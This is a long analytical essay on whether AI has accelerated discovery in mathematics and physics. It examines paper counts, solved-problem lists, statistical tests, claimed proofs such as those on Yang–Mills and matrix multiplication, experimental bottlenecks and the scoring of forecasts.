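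METR found no clear acceleration in optimisation, where people try to make a program faster or a file smaller. The chess program Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, with no sign of a recent change. In a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, AI systems made five contributions, which account for a fairly small share of the progress. METR finds these results puzzling, because one research team reported in January that a simple model set new records on all five optimisation problems it tried.

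One possible explanation is money. Anthropic, for example, offered up to $100 million in computing credits for finding and fixing security flaws. Mathematics has also attracted a lot of spending, and Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* describes the companies' results there as an unusual form of marketing. If this spending explains much of the rise in mathematics, the rate of discovery could fall again when the companies move their marketing to something else.

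### Counting papers

METR concluded that discovery in mathematics had probably accelerated but that the change was hard to measure. Its most dramatic data series is the number of papers posted to arXiv, where mathematicians and physicists share papers before journals review them. Combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things, had 377 submissions in January 2026, close to the 2025 average of 368 a month, and 743 in July. METR warns against reading this as a count of discoveries; a paper may contain several important results or none.

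Submissions to the site as a whole were still rising after METR's note. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports a record 40,363 in September 2026, up from 20,569 two years earlier. The figure for September 2025 was 26,646, according to RMF24's *Upadek cennego archiwum. Naukowcy tracą kontrolę na rzecz AI?* (2026). September submissions therefore grew by about 30% in the first year and 51% in the second.

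Many of the extra papers may add little. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told The Insider (2026) that a fairly small share of authors submit many poor papers. Moderators also see single pieces of work split into several submissions.

Since 1 October, arXiv has allowed each person only two submissions a month, so later figures aren't comparable with earlier ones, and a fall in October wouldn't show that people were writing less. The count also leaves out the 722 manuscripts OpenAI released in October, because the company posted them on the code-sharing site GitHub. That is nearly as many papers as arXiv received in combinatorics in July.

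Even the choice of date can exaggerate a rise in the number of papers. *Looks Like it is Happening…* (Woit, 2026) counted 659 papers in one area of theoretical physics for January 2025 and 1,137 for January 2026, a rise of 73%. A reader suggested that Woit had counted papers by the date of their latest revision, which moves older papers into recent months. When Woit recounted by original submission date, the numbers were 544 and 617, a rise of 13%.

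### Counting solved problems

Lists of open problems that mathematicians wrote before AI could solve them are a better guide to the rate of discovery than paper counts, because an expert had already judged the problems worth solving. But people solve very few of these problems. The table updates METR's figures for three famous lists.

| List | Solved by August 2026 | Changes since then |
|---|---|---|
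| Hilbert's problems (1900) | 12 of 28 entries, the last in 1998 | Riemann hypothesis verified |
| Smale's problems (1998) | 5 of 18, one with AI | Riemann hypothesis verified, Navier–Stokes claimed |
| Millennium Prize Problems (2000) | 1 of 7 | Riemann hypothesis verified, Navier–Stokes claimed |

The Riemann hypothesis is on all three lists, so adding up the last column would count one proof three times. Before 2026, people had solved one Millennium problem in about 25 years. At that rate, the chance of solving another in any given year is about 4%, so even one verified solution is some evidence of a change. But a rate based on a single event is extremely uncertain.

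It can also be unclear whether a problem is solved. The Simons Foundation's *Solved, Unsolved and Unsolvable* (2026) explains that a question on Hilbert's list may be solved in one context and still open in others. The same is true of the Navier–Stokes problem, because OpenAI's claim covers only flows with an outside force.

The evidence from other lists is mixed. People have solved 17 of the 78 questions about geometry and computing in the Open Problems Project, but 13 of those solutions date from 2010 or earlier. METR found no solutions credited to AI and, if anything, a slower pace in recent years.

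The Erdős list has many more problems, but its solution dates are unreliable. METR used the year of the paper cited for each solution, although Thomas Bloom warns that his site isn't a record of how quickly people solve the problems. The resulting series rises in 2024 and again in 2026, when AI systems get credit for many of the solutions. METR can't explain the first rise, and whatever caused it might also account for part of the second.

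A count also gives an easy Erdős problem the same weight as a hard one. In January 2026 Terence Tao observed that the solutions in which AI did most of the work tended to be the simplest, according to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*. He estimated that only 1–2% of the open problems were easy enough for AI to solve with minimal human help. By the end of October, people and AI systems had solved a quarter of the 68 problems Bloom chose for their difficulty and interest.

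That suggests a real change in what is solvable, although the two percentages measure different things. But it doesn't give us a before-and-after comparison. Bloom chose only problems that were still open in August, so the number solved before then had to be zero.

All these counts are still far below the most extreme predictions. METR quotes Bartosz Naskręcki, who said in August that the year should end with "at least a million proven conjectures and solved open problems". OpenAI's October release contained 372 families of results.

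### A test on Green's list

The mathematician Ben Green has circulated a list of 100 open problems since 2018, and people solve enough of them for a simple statistical test. METR found 13 solutions dated from 2019 to 2025, or about 1.86 a year. By mid-August 2026 it had found three more. Liam Price and GPT-5.4 Pro settled Problem 44, Astra settled half of Problem 100, and the mathematicians Ma, Tang and Xu settled Problem 90.

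Suppose the rate hasn't changed. We can then use a Poisson model, which describes events that happen independently at a constant average rate. If we expect λ events in some period, the chance of exactly *k* events is

e^−λ λ^*k* / *k*!.

For seven and a half months at the old rate, λ = 1.86 × 7.5/12, or about 1.16. The chance of having at most two solutions is

e^−1.16 (1 + 1.16 + 1.16²/2) ≈ 0.89,

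so the chance of three or more is about 11%. For a full year λ is 1.86, and the chance of five or more is about 4%. The three solutions are therefore weak evidence that the rate has risen, and two more by the end of December would make the evidence stronger.

Both percentages assume, among other things, that the underlying rate is exactly 1.86 a year, but 13 solutions could easily come from a somewhat higher or lower rate. If we allow for this by calculating how often so many of the total would fall in the latest period by chance, the 11% rises to about 14% and the 4% to about 6%.

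We also have to count solutions in the same way before and after. The 13 earlier solutions come from Green's revision of December 2025, whereas METR identified the three later ones, which Green hadn't yet marked as solved. One of the three answers only half of a problem. If we leave it out, the chance of two or more solutions is about 32%, so there is hardly any evidence of a rise.

It is also doubtful that the solutions are independent, because one company can solve many problems with the same model and announce them on the same day. If OpenAI's October release turned out to settle three of Green's problems, the count for 2026 would pass five. But that would be closer to one event than to three, so the 4% figure wouldn't apply.

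Finally, we should choose the list before looking at the results. METR examined five lists, not counting the Erdős problems. If all five were suitable for this test, independent of one another and unchanged in their rates, there would be about a 44% chance that at least one would produce a result with a probability of 11% or less.

The test is also poor at detecting a real change. Even if the rate had doubled to 3.7 a year, the chance of three or more solutions in seven and a half months would be only 41%. An ordinary result on Green's list would therefore have been very weak evidence that the rate had not changed.

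### The matrix multiplication record

METR's series for matrix multiplication changed dramatically within two months of the note. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices by the school method takes about *n*³ operations. Better methods lower the exponent. Mathematicians had reduced the best known exponent to 2.8074 by 1969 and 2.3755 by 1990. Six improvements after 2010 lowered it only from 2.3737 to 2.371339. In August, METR saw no sign of acceleration.

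OpenAI's October release included a claimed proof that the exponent can come as close as we like to 2.25. If the proof is correct, this improvement is about 50 times as large as the previous six combined.

On 24 November OpenAI claimed that the exponent for matrix multiplication can't go below 2.25. According to Xataka's *Hemos pasado 57 años buscando el 'santo grial' de las multiplicaciones*, the new paper says that any method for multiplying two grids of numbers with *n* rows and columns needs at least half of *n*^2.25 multiplications or divisions, even if additions aren't counted. For grids with 1,024 rows and columns, the school method uses about 1.07 billion multiplications and the 1969 method about 282 million. The claimed minimum is about 3 million, which is so far below both that we can't work out from the two papers how many a real program would need.

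The argument works by contradiction. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI susține că a rezolvat o problemă matematică*, the argument connects matrix multiplication to checking a list for repeated items. A faster way to multiply matrices would make that check easier than a known theorem allows.

Nobody had announced an independent check when the paper came out, and its Lean proof covers only methods that don't use division. Kasanmascheff reports in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that Zhi-Wei Sun, whose conjectures made up more than a third of Adamczewski's OEIS test, claims the best possible exponent is 2, which contradicts the paper's claim.

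If OpenAI is right, the record can never improve again. METR's graph would show a single large drop followed by a flat line, even though mathematicians would know more about the question than before. A series that tracks progress on one problem stops being useful once somebody solves it. Neither paper provides a faster program, so they don't contradict METR's finding about practical optimisation.

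### Results that companies keep secret

A company's proof doesn't count towards the rate of discovery until the company releases it, which makes release dates a misleading guide to the pace of the work. Suppose a company proves 50 theorems a month for eight months and publishes them all at the end. A graph would show no results for seven months and then 400 in the eighth.

International Business Times reports that OpenAI announced the first 100 or so solutions in September, before its October release, without naming the problems or saying when it would publish the proofs. A monthly count would therefore exaggerate how suddenly the model became productive.

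Some proofs stay private for longer. On 26 October OpenAI said its model had solved part of another Millennium problem by proving that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe forces between particles, has a sound mathematical basis. Hindustan Times reports that the company gave the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists, who want to be convinced it is correct before releasing it. If the proof is right, its publication date will depend on how quickly they can check it.

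Companies have another reason to delay publishing security research, because a published method of attack could help attackers. On 30 November Anthropic released four papers on lattice cryptography, which protects data with hard problems about grids of points in many dimensions. One describes how a quantum computer could solve some of the problems behind two encryption standards faster than before, but only when the keys are far longer than anyone uses. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reports that the attack would need a machine with more atoms than the observable universe.

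Anthropic had already shared drafts with outside cryptographers and the US government. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026) quotes the company as saying it was now publishing the "most impactful" papers, which suggests there may be others. The public could learn of this result quickly because it threatened nobody. A practical attack might stay secret much longer, so some of the most important discoveries could be the last to be counted.

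Secrecy may also explain why METR found no acceleration in optimisation. AI companies have good commercial reasons to keep faster training methods secret, and Anthropic limits how much its public Claude Fable 5 model helps with this kind of work. METR thinks it quite plausible that the companies are making such discoveries at an increasing rate without disclosing them.

The Week's *Mathspocalypse now* (2026) reports that some mathematicians publish early so that AI doesn't beat them to a result. Others no longer end their papers with conjectures, in case companies feed the conjectures to a model. Early publication moves results from next year's count into this year's, and withholding conjectures leaves fewer entries for future lists of open problems.

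### Does a result count before anyone understands it?

The number of discoveries also depends on whether we count a result when it appears or when people have checked and absorbed it. Suppose a field produces *A* results a month and experts can check and absorb at most *C*. When *A* exceeds *C*, experts still absorb only *C* results a month, and the backlog grows by *A* − *C* each month.

With *A* = 100 and *C* = 120, the experts can keep up. If AI raises *A* to 400, the same field produces four times as many results, but its experts absorb only 20% more, and 280 results join the backlog every month. The loss may be smaller than it looks if the experts can find the most important results and read those first.

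Reviewing capacity is already under strain. Xataka's *El mayor repositorio científico del mundo ha colapsado tras recibir 40.000 pre-prints* (2026) reports that arXiv has between 150 and 300 volunteer moderators. That is about 135 to 270 of September's submissions per moderator, and moderators only screen papers without checking the mathematics in depth. One specialist spending a week on each of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts would need about 14 years. Kevin Buzzard told RMF24 that he now needs AI to help him pick out the valuable papers from each day's new ones.

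AI may also increase *C*. After GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle proved Erdős Problem 728 in January, several people used AI tools to turn the Lean proof into ordinary prose and connect it to earlier research. The first version was clumsy, but Tao thought that after a few revisions it came close to the standard of a research paper. He was more impressed by how quickly they could write and rewrite the explanation than by the solution.

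A fast explanation is useful only if somebody has the training to follow it, which is why Gowers worries about a literature that no human community understands. According to The Decoder, he fears that fewer people will spend years developing deep expertise if machines can do the research. The number of experts would then fall as the number of papers rose, so in the model above, *C* would shrink while *A* grew.

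In September, 28 Fields medallists made a related objection in an open letter, which more than 8,000 other mathematicians have since signed. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) summarises their concern that AI companies could end lines of research too early by using open problems to test models. People working on a hard problem often develop methods that are more valuable than the answer, and a model that goes straight to the answer may leave nothing for others to build on.

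In *Slopocalypse*, his post on the October release, Woit argues that solved problems were only ever a proxy for new understanding. The proxy worked reasonably well when people had to understand a problem to solve it, but it works less well when a company can run a model on 4,000 problems. A count of solutions from 2026 may therefore not be comparable to one from 2016.

Tao is more hopeful about a kind of big mathematics, in which AI helps "industrialize" research. Mathematicians would spend more time checking proofs, explaining them, deciding which ones matter and fitting them into textbooks and wider theories. He thinks this will require new ways of working and new shared infrastructure. Until mathematicians have built these, we can't tell from his plan how much *C* would rise.

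Reuse is probably the best practical sign that a discovery has become part of a field's knowledge. Mathematicians began reusing the ideas behind the unit-distance disproof within a week, but hardly anyone can yet use the ideas in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. That proof is clearly new and correct, but so far mathematicians can only cite its result and have learned almost no new methods from it.

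## Would a change in mathematics carry over to physics?

A sharp rise in mathematical discovery would probably carry over to the parts of physics that rely on reasoning and calculation, but much less to the parts that depend on measurement. Physicists make at least four kinds of discovery and check each kind differently.

| Kind of discovery | Example | How physicists check it |
|---|---|---|
| A theorem about an existing theory | OpenAI's proof about Yang–Mills theory | A proof checker, plus experts who confirm that it is the right theorem |
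| A difficult calculation | A formula for how gluons scatter | A second method, known cases and consistency rules |
| A new theory | Einstein's special relativity | Old measurements, then new ones |
| A finding about nature | The Higgs boson, found in 2012 | Measurement, preferably by more than one team |

All three mechanisms can help with theorems and calculations. Many instances can try different routes, a computer can often test the answer, and a model can recall useful results from the literature. Alex Lupsasca, a physicist who now works at OpenAI, once got stuck on an equation for the magnetic fields around pulsars. Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026) reports that ChatGPT solved it in 11 minutes using an identity from an obscure Norwegian journal of the 1950s, though its answer contained a typo.

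The mechanisms help less with new theories. AI instances can propose thousands of candidates, and a program can discard those that contradict themselves or existing data, but choosing among the rest may require a new measurement. For findings about nature, models can help design an experiment and analyse its results, but somebody still has to collect the data.

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes claim concerns a theorem about what the equations of an existing theory imply. Those equations stop describing real water at the scale of molecules.

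### A formula for gluons

Gluons are the particles that carry the strong force, which holds atomic nuclei together. To predict what happens when they collide, physicists calculate an amplitude, a number whose squared size gives a probability. They usually do this by adding up Feynman diagrams, each representing one way the collision could happen. The number of diagrams grows faster than exponentially with the number of gluons, yet the sum sometimes simplifies to a very short formula.

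Each gluon can spin in one of two ways, called plus and minus. Textbooks give an argument that the amplitude from the simplest diagrams is zero when one gluon is minus and the rest are plus. Each gluon has a polarisation vector, and every term in the calculation must pair each of these vectors with another one or with a gluon's momentum. With a convenient choice of reference direction, pairing any two polarisation vectors gives zero, so a nonzero term must pair each vector with a momentum. But the diagrams supply at most *n* − 2 momenta for the *n* vectors, so every term is zero. With five gluons, for example, there are at most three momenta for five vectors.

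In *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero*, Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026) describe an exception. If the momenta line up in a special way, the convenient choice requires dividing by zero, so the argument fails. This alignment is possible in a mathematical space with two dimensions of time and two of space, or if the momenta are complex numbers. No collider can produce such gluons. The textbook conclusion still holds for ordinary momenta when there are more than three gluons, and *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory* (2026) derives it another way.

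The physicists supplied the problem and much of the early work. Andrew Strominger of Harvard, David Skinner and Alfredo Guevara already suspected that the amplitude needn't be zero. Guevara had found an extremely complicated expression for it that they couldn't simplify. They tried ChatGPT in spring 2025, and Strominger says "it just fumbled".

In January 2026, Strominger took the problem to OpenAI at Lupsasca's invitation. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026) reports that the physicists had worked out the amplitudes by hand for up to six gluons, where the expression has 32 terms. GPT-5.2 Pro simplified these expressions for the case where one minus gluon decays into several plus gluons. It then found a pattern and proposed a formula for any number of gluons.

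For *n* gluons, the main part of the amplitude is a product of *n* − 2 factors of the form

½(σ + τ),

where σ and τ are each +1 or −1, depending on the momenta. Each factor is therefore −1, 0 or 1, and so is the product. For six gluons, four short factors do the work of the 32 terms.

A separate internal model then spent about 12 hours on the problem, arrived at the same formula and proved it. The physicists took a week to check the calculations by hand and write the paper. They used an established method that builds the amplitude for many gluons from those for fewer, and confirmed that the formula behaves correctly as one gluon's energy approaches zero.

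OpenAI calls the proof "formal", but that needn't mean a computer checked it. On a forum for Lean users, David Michael Roberts suspected that the physicists used the word for what mathematicians would call an informal proof (Zulip Chat Archive, 2026).

ChatGPT had done something similar with the balanced networks, turning a few known cases into a general rule. Nima Arkani-Hamed, a physicist at the Institute for Advanced Study, had long thought that computers might be able to automate the search for simple formulas. Lupsasca calls the result the first significant discovery in theoretical physics by an AI, though he works for the company that made the model. Strominger is less sure how much difference the model made. He thinks the physicists might have found the trick themselves the next day, or might never have found it.

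Anthropic (2026), a competitor of OpenAI, called the result genuinely new but asked how far the method would generalise. The method has already worked on at least one closely related problem. *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026) extends the result to gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity. The full amplitude for five gravitons has 44 terms, but in one region it reduces to a product of three short factors.

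AI models had helped with this kind of calculation before. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Brookhaven Physicist Teams with AI to Solve a Decades-old Physics Maze* describes a test on an unpublished paper about magnets. The physicist, Yin, asked OpenAI's o3-mini-high to derive the mathematics, and its version of one critical equation was equivalent to his own but far more elegant.

Two benchmarks give a broader test. TPBench, released in early 2025, contains 57 problems in cosmology and high-energy theory, from undergraduate exercises to research. Models at the time failed to solve most of its research-level problems. CritPt, released that September, contains 71 challenges that more than 50 physicists created from their own research, with answers that a program can check. At its release, the best model, GPT-5, solved about 5% without tools and about 10% when it could write and run code.

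Those scores predate GPT-5.2 and all later models, so they are a starting point for measuring progress and don't show what current systems can do. The problems also have known answers. Even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model can choose a calculation worth doing, as the physicists did with the gluons.

### What does it mean for Yang–Mills theory to exist?

The theory behind gluons is also the subject of a Millennium Prize Problem. Chen-Ning Yang and Robert Mills built the first version in 1953 and 1954, and by the 1970s it had become part of the foundation of the Standard Model, the current theory of particles. Physicists trust its predictions because they match measurements closely. But they usually calculate those predictions by approximation, and nobody had shown that an exact, consistent theory exists behind them.

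Mathematicians often look for one by starting with an approximate version on a grid of points inside a finite box, where every quantity is well defined. They then shrink the grid spacing towards zero and let the box grow without limit. To prove existence, they have to show that the calculated quantities approach definite values and that the resulting theory obeys the accepted axioms. They also have to show that the construction is not just a complicated description of particles that never interact, a possibility a reader raised in the comments on *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), a post by Peter Woit of Columbia University.

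The Millennium problem also asks for a proof of the mass gap. A theory has a mass gap if its lightest particle has a mass greater than zero, so that every state other than empty space has at least some fixed amount of energy. Light has no mass gap, because a photon can have arbitrarily little energy. A proof for Yang–Mills theory might help explain why quarks bind into protons and neutrons.

OpenAI claims to have proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory but not the mass gap. Its announcement of 26 October, which Woit quotes, says its models produced the existence proof on 9 September and a proof for quantum chromodynamics (QCD), the theory of quarks and gluons, nine days later. The Lean version of the Yang–Mills proof was ready on 16 October.

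OpenAI left the release of the 1,147-page manuscript to five physicists. It asked the Nobel laureate David Gross to form the group, and he recruited Michael Douglas, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov, according to Троицкий вариант — Наука's *AI штурмует теорию Янга — Миллса* (2026). Jaffe had written the official description of the problem with Edward Witten.

On 10 November the committee said it was satisfied with the proof for pure Yang–Mills theory, which has gluons but no quarks. It released about a million lines of Lean code but kept the manuscript private. The committee said "we do not claim to fully understand" the manuscript, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. The physicists had mainly checked that the Lean code addressed the right problem.

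That check mattered. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) report that OpenAI's formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. They had to devise stronger tests, which the submission passed. They also found that the submission didn't properly credit the earlier work it was based on.

After much criticism for withholding the proof, the committee released all its remaining material on 25 November, marked as unassessed. It wants the physics community to decide whether groups like it should withhold results for a short, fixed period while checking them.

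### Is it half of the Millennium problem?

OpenAI describes the existence proof as part of the Millennium problem. Woit disagrees in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* (2026), pointing out that Jaffe and Witten's official description explicitly rules out "weak existence" unless the solver also establishes other properties, such as the mass gap.

A weak existence proof of this kind shows that some selection of ever-larger boxes leads to a theory, but another selection might lead to a different one. The sequence 1, −1, 1, −1, … has a similar ambiguity. It never settles down, but because it is bounded, we can always pick out terms that do. Taking every other term gives 1, 1, 1, … or −1, −1, −1, …, depending on where we start. HeadTopics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim* reports that the paper accompanying the Lean code acknowledges that it doesn't prove the limit for an infinitely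 large box is unique.

The committee has accepted the theorem, but it is doubtful that the theorem meets the prize's own standard for existence. The mass gap is still open either way.

OpenAI's broader claims have weaker support. The manuscript also covers a version of QCD and a theory that OpenAI calls a unified completion of the Standard Model. Woit argues in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* (2026) that the second theory has nothing to do with the Standard Model because it has no Higgs field, which gives many particles their mass. He also finds nothing in the QCD part about the physics of most interest, such as why quarks stay bound together. The committee's assessments of both parts are still very incomplete.

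Witten nevertheless calls the existence proof a very important milestone. It builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban of Rutgers University developed in the 1980s. Witten found Balaban's programme very complex but saw no fatal obstacle in it, and he believes that ten Balabans would have finished it by the 1990s. If he is right, the work is nearly ideal for many copies of a capable model. He knows of no comparable starting point for the mass gap and guesses that a proof is "pretty far off".

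He doesn't expect the existence proof to change how physicists work. They were already using Yang–Mills theory, and the proof doesn't change its predictions. Theorems of this kind could therefore arrive much faster without our knowledge of nature growing at a similar rate.

In November, another startup, Physical Superintelligence, announced a theorem on the border of physics and computing. Quanta Magazine reports that the company claims to have proved a conjecture about quantum computers that Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis made in 2009.

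### New theories have no statement to prove

OpenAI's model had a fixed target in Yang–Mills theory. Vishnu Jejjala, a physicist at the University of the Witwatersrand, told HeadTopics that the theory was known, a strategy existed and a computer could check the answer line by line. None of this is true of quantum gravity, the theory that would reconcile quantum mechanics with Einstein's account of gravity. Physicists haven't agreed on what someone would have to prove, and they may need a new principle before they can agree.

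A program can look for laws that fit data, but many laws may fit the same data. Suppose we measure a quantity *y* at *x* = 0, 1 and 2 and get 0, 1 and 4. The law *y* = *x*² fits perfectly, but so does

*y* = *x*² + *c* *x*(*x* − 1)(*x* − 2)

for every value of *c*, because the extra term is zero at all three points. At *x* = 3 the first law predicts 9, while the law with *c* = 1 predicts 15. Computing power can produce endless laws of this kind, but we have to measure *y* at some other point to choose between them.

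Scientists often prefer the simplest law that fits. *Quo Vadis?* (Jedlička, 2026) describes an early program, BACON, that tried to find simple numerical laws relating two variables. Simplicity is a useful guide, but it can mislead. In 1974 Howard Georgi and Sheldon Glashow proposed an elegant theory that unified three of the four known forces. It predicted that protons very occasionally decay, but experiments in the 1980s didn't see the expected decays, which ruled out the theory's simplest version.

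Without an easy way to check results, physicists also have a harder time deciding which AI-written papers to read. Woit says that if a paper includes a Lean proof of something new and important, mathematicians know it contains something worthwhile, even if it is badly written. Physicists have no such assurance about a paper proposing a new theory of gravity, and language models are very good at making worthless work look valuable.

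In June 2026, Burtsev, He and colleagues wrote in *How AI is reshaping discovery in maths and physics* that no AI system had yet invented the kind of radically new concept behind the deepest advances. They mention Einstein, who developed special relativity after noticing that classical mechanics and the equations of electromagnetism disagreed about light. A model might find such a contradiction in the literature, but it would also need to identify which assumption to give up.

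### The experimental bottleneck

Neither the gluon formula nor the Yang–Mills proof is a new prediction that an experiment has confirmed. The formula applies to gluons no collider can produce, and Yang–Mills theory had passed its experimental tests long before the proof. There is a clear case of experiments confirming AI predictions in biology. In a 2020 contest, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted protein structures that laboratories had measured but not yet published, many of them very accurately.

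Experiments in physics can take decades. Theorists proposed the field behind the Higgs boson in 1964, and physicists found the particle in 2012, after building the Large Hadron Collider. Faster theoretical work in 1964 would have done little to speed up the discovery without a machine powerful enough to produce the particle.

Progress in physics is sometimes limited by how rarely an event occurs in nature. A thousand tonnes of water contain about 3.3 × 10³² protons. If a proton lived for 10³¹ years on average, we would expect about 33 decays a year in a tank that size. If it lived for 10³⁴ years, we would expect one every 30 years. A tank 50 times larger would raise that to one or two a year, but it would require digging a cavern, building the detector and paying for both.

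Suppose a project takes ten years, with three years of theory and seven years of building equipment and taking measurements. If AI made the theory instantaneous, the project would take seven years and run

10/7 ≈ 1.4

times as fast. This is Amdahl's law again, with the experiments as the work that AI can't speed up. If theory took nine of the ten years, the same improvement would make the project ten times as fast.

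The rate of discovery may rise even less than the speed of a single project. Suppose a laboratory has one machine, each experiment occupies it for seven years, and theorists prepare the next experiment while the current one is running. The laboratory then finishes one project every seven years, whether the theory takes three years or three seconds. Faster theory would help the laboratory choose better experiments without increasing the number it finishes.

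Calculation can also be the slow part. Guevara and colleagues note that theory and experiment agree to 14 decimal places in the best case, which took more than half a century of analytic and numerical work to reach. When a measurement is already more precise than the prediction, a faster calculation can reveal a disagreement without new equipment. AI systems could also search data that particle physicists and astronomers have already collected, so some findings about nature may not need a new experiment.

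### Could better theory reduce the number of experiments?

The 1.4-fold estimate assumes that the project still needs the same seven years of experiments, but good theory can make some of them unnecessary. Suppose 16 theories are equally plausible and each experiment takes the same time. If physicists test one theory at a time, they need about eight experiments on average to find the right one. If they can design experiments that each rule out half of the remaining theories, they need four, because the number of theories left falls from 16 to 8, 4, 2 and then 1.

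If the seven years of experiments shrank in the same proportion, they would take about 3.3 years. If the theory work were also instantaneous, the ten-year project would run about three times as fast. This speedup depends on experiments that clearly distinguish between the theories, and quantum gravity may have no affordable experiment of this kind. Kevin Goldstein, also at the University of the Witwatersrand, told HeadTopics that he considers experiment the biggest obstacle because the relevant energies are so hard to reach.

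AlphaFold suggests that a good predictor can save a lot of experimental work. Finding a protein's structure in the laboratory is slow and laborious, and a prediction can sometimes replace that work or show researchers where to begin. But AlphaFold was trained on a large collection of structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring, and no similar collection exists for particles that nobody has observed.

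Agrawal, McHale and Oettl found that better predictions can also increase the demand for experiments. Physicists might then make more discoveries while their laboratories became busier.

Robots could relieve some of that pressure. Jedlička describes "self-driving" laboratories, in which AI systems plan experiments and robots carry them out. These could run many small experiments day and night, which would help most in fields such as materials research, where a sample may fit on a bench. Burtsev and colleagues point out that such systems still have to wait for reactions and deal with noisy data. A robot can start the next test as soon as the last one ends, but it can't shorten a test that requires a sample to spend a week in a furnace.

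## How should a forecast of a phase transition be tested?

Many people made dated predictions about AI and famous mathematical problems before the results of 2026, so we can already check some of them. When a forecast includes a probability, the usual measure is the Brier score. If a forecaster gives an event probability *p*, the score is

(*p* − *o*)²,

where *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Someone who was certain and right scores 0, someone who was certain and wrong scores 1, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

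Forecasters do best under this rule by giving their honest opinion. If the true chance of an event is *q*, a forecaster who says *p* can expect a score of

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²,

which is smallest when *p* = *q*.

### Optimists and sceptics

Bartosz Naskręcki made the most ambitious forecast in this debate when he predicted, in August 2026, at least a million proven conjectures and solved problems by the end of the year. METR quotes him as starting from more than 1,000 a month, with growth speeding up each cycle. To reach a total of a million by the end of December from 1,000 in August, the monthly number would have to grow more than fivefold every month. Even OpenAI's October release contained only hundreds of results, so the year's total will probably be hundreds of times smaller than he forecast. Naskręcki also expected 99% of the questions open in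 August to be answered, but three-quarters of the 68 conjectures Thomas Bloom chose were still open in late October.

The year has a few weeks left, but both parts of the forecast look almost certain to fail. Naskręcki also didn't say which conjectures count, so a million dull ones would satisfy the first part.

Demis Hassabis came much closer. At the beginning of 2025 he said that Google DeepMind might be a year and a half away from solving a Millennium problem, which would have been the middle of 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. A different company, OpenAI, claimed its Navier–Stokes proof a few months after that, in September, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

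On the sceptical side, Scientific American wrote in February 2026 that AI was "still nowhere near being able to solve major open problems in math". Three months later, OpenAI announced its disproof of the unit-distance conjecture. The statement may have been true of the systems available in February, but it was a poor guide to the rest of the year.

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, is a more useful sceptic to check because he gave numbers. Willison (2025) quotes him writing in July 2025 that an AI-generated proof of the Riemann hypothesis was "obviously not" clearly on the horizon. In an interview with Epoch AI in January 2026, he gave a proof about a 15% chance within ten years, with or without AI. The proof came ten months later, which gives him a Brier score of 0.72. That is a bad score, but it doesn't show that his judgement was bad, because events with a 15%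 chance should happen about one time in seven. He also expected a proof to carry over an argument about finite number systems, which is roughly what Levent Alpöge says he did.

Litt predicted in the same interview that AI would not solve any Millennium problem autonomously within ten years. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't contradict this prediction, because Alpöge chose the approach. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof might contradict it, if the proof is correct and the idea of using a smooth force didn't come from people.

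In March 2025 Litt also made a bet with Tamay Besiroglu, who co-founded an AI company. Litt offered 3 to 1 odds that by 2030 AI would not be able to write papers by itself that were as good as the best few of 2025. Under the terms in Besiroglu's *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k* (2025), the papers must be in number theory, each can use at most $100,000 of computing, and nobody may give the AI detailed mathematical guidance. Litt told Epoch AI that the ability also has to be repeatable, so one lucky counterexample wouldn't be enough. The bet's weak point is that Litt is both a party to it and its judge, though he wrote in February 2026 that he expected to lose, according to Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026).

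In 2023, Terence Tao predicted that the AI of 2026, used properly and combined with tools such as proof checkers, would be a trustworthy co-author in mathematical research. He was right that AI would be a co-author. Whether it is trustworthy is harder to judge, because models still write false proofs that sound confident, but mathematicians don't have to trust the model when its proof passes Lean.

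Other forecasts on both sides are too vague to score. In February 2026, Chenyang An predicted that by December AI systems would produce more correct proofs on hard, unseen problems than a randomly chosen professional mathematician given similar time. In August, Schneier (2026) wrote in *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* that AI models were nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians. Both could be right, since experienced mathematicians do much more than write proofs. To score An's forecast, somebody would have to randomly select mathematicians and give them the same problems and deadline as the models. Neither First Proof nor FrontierMath Erdős did this.

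Zucker's *You Should Do a Breakthrough* reported in July that Kevin Barreto expects that in about two years language models will create new mathematical theory on the level of the most important recent human work. Unless someone specifies now which recent theories set that level, people will argue in 2028 about whether the forecast came true.

### How the rules decide the score

Forecasting sites give precise probabilities, but these can depend as much on the exact wording of the question as on the mathematics. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem. The median answers were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Dan Mayland, a "superforecaster" with a record of unusually accurate predictions, gave 2%, 40% and 80% for the same years.

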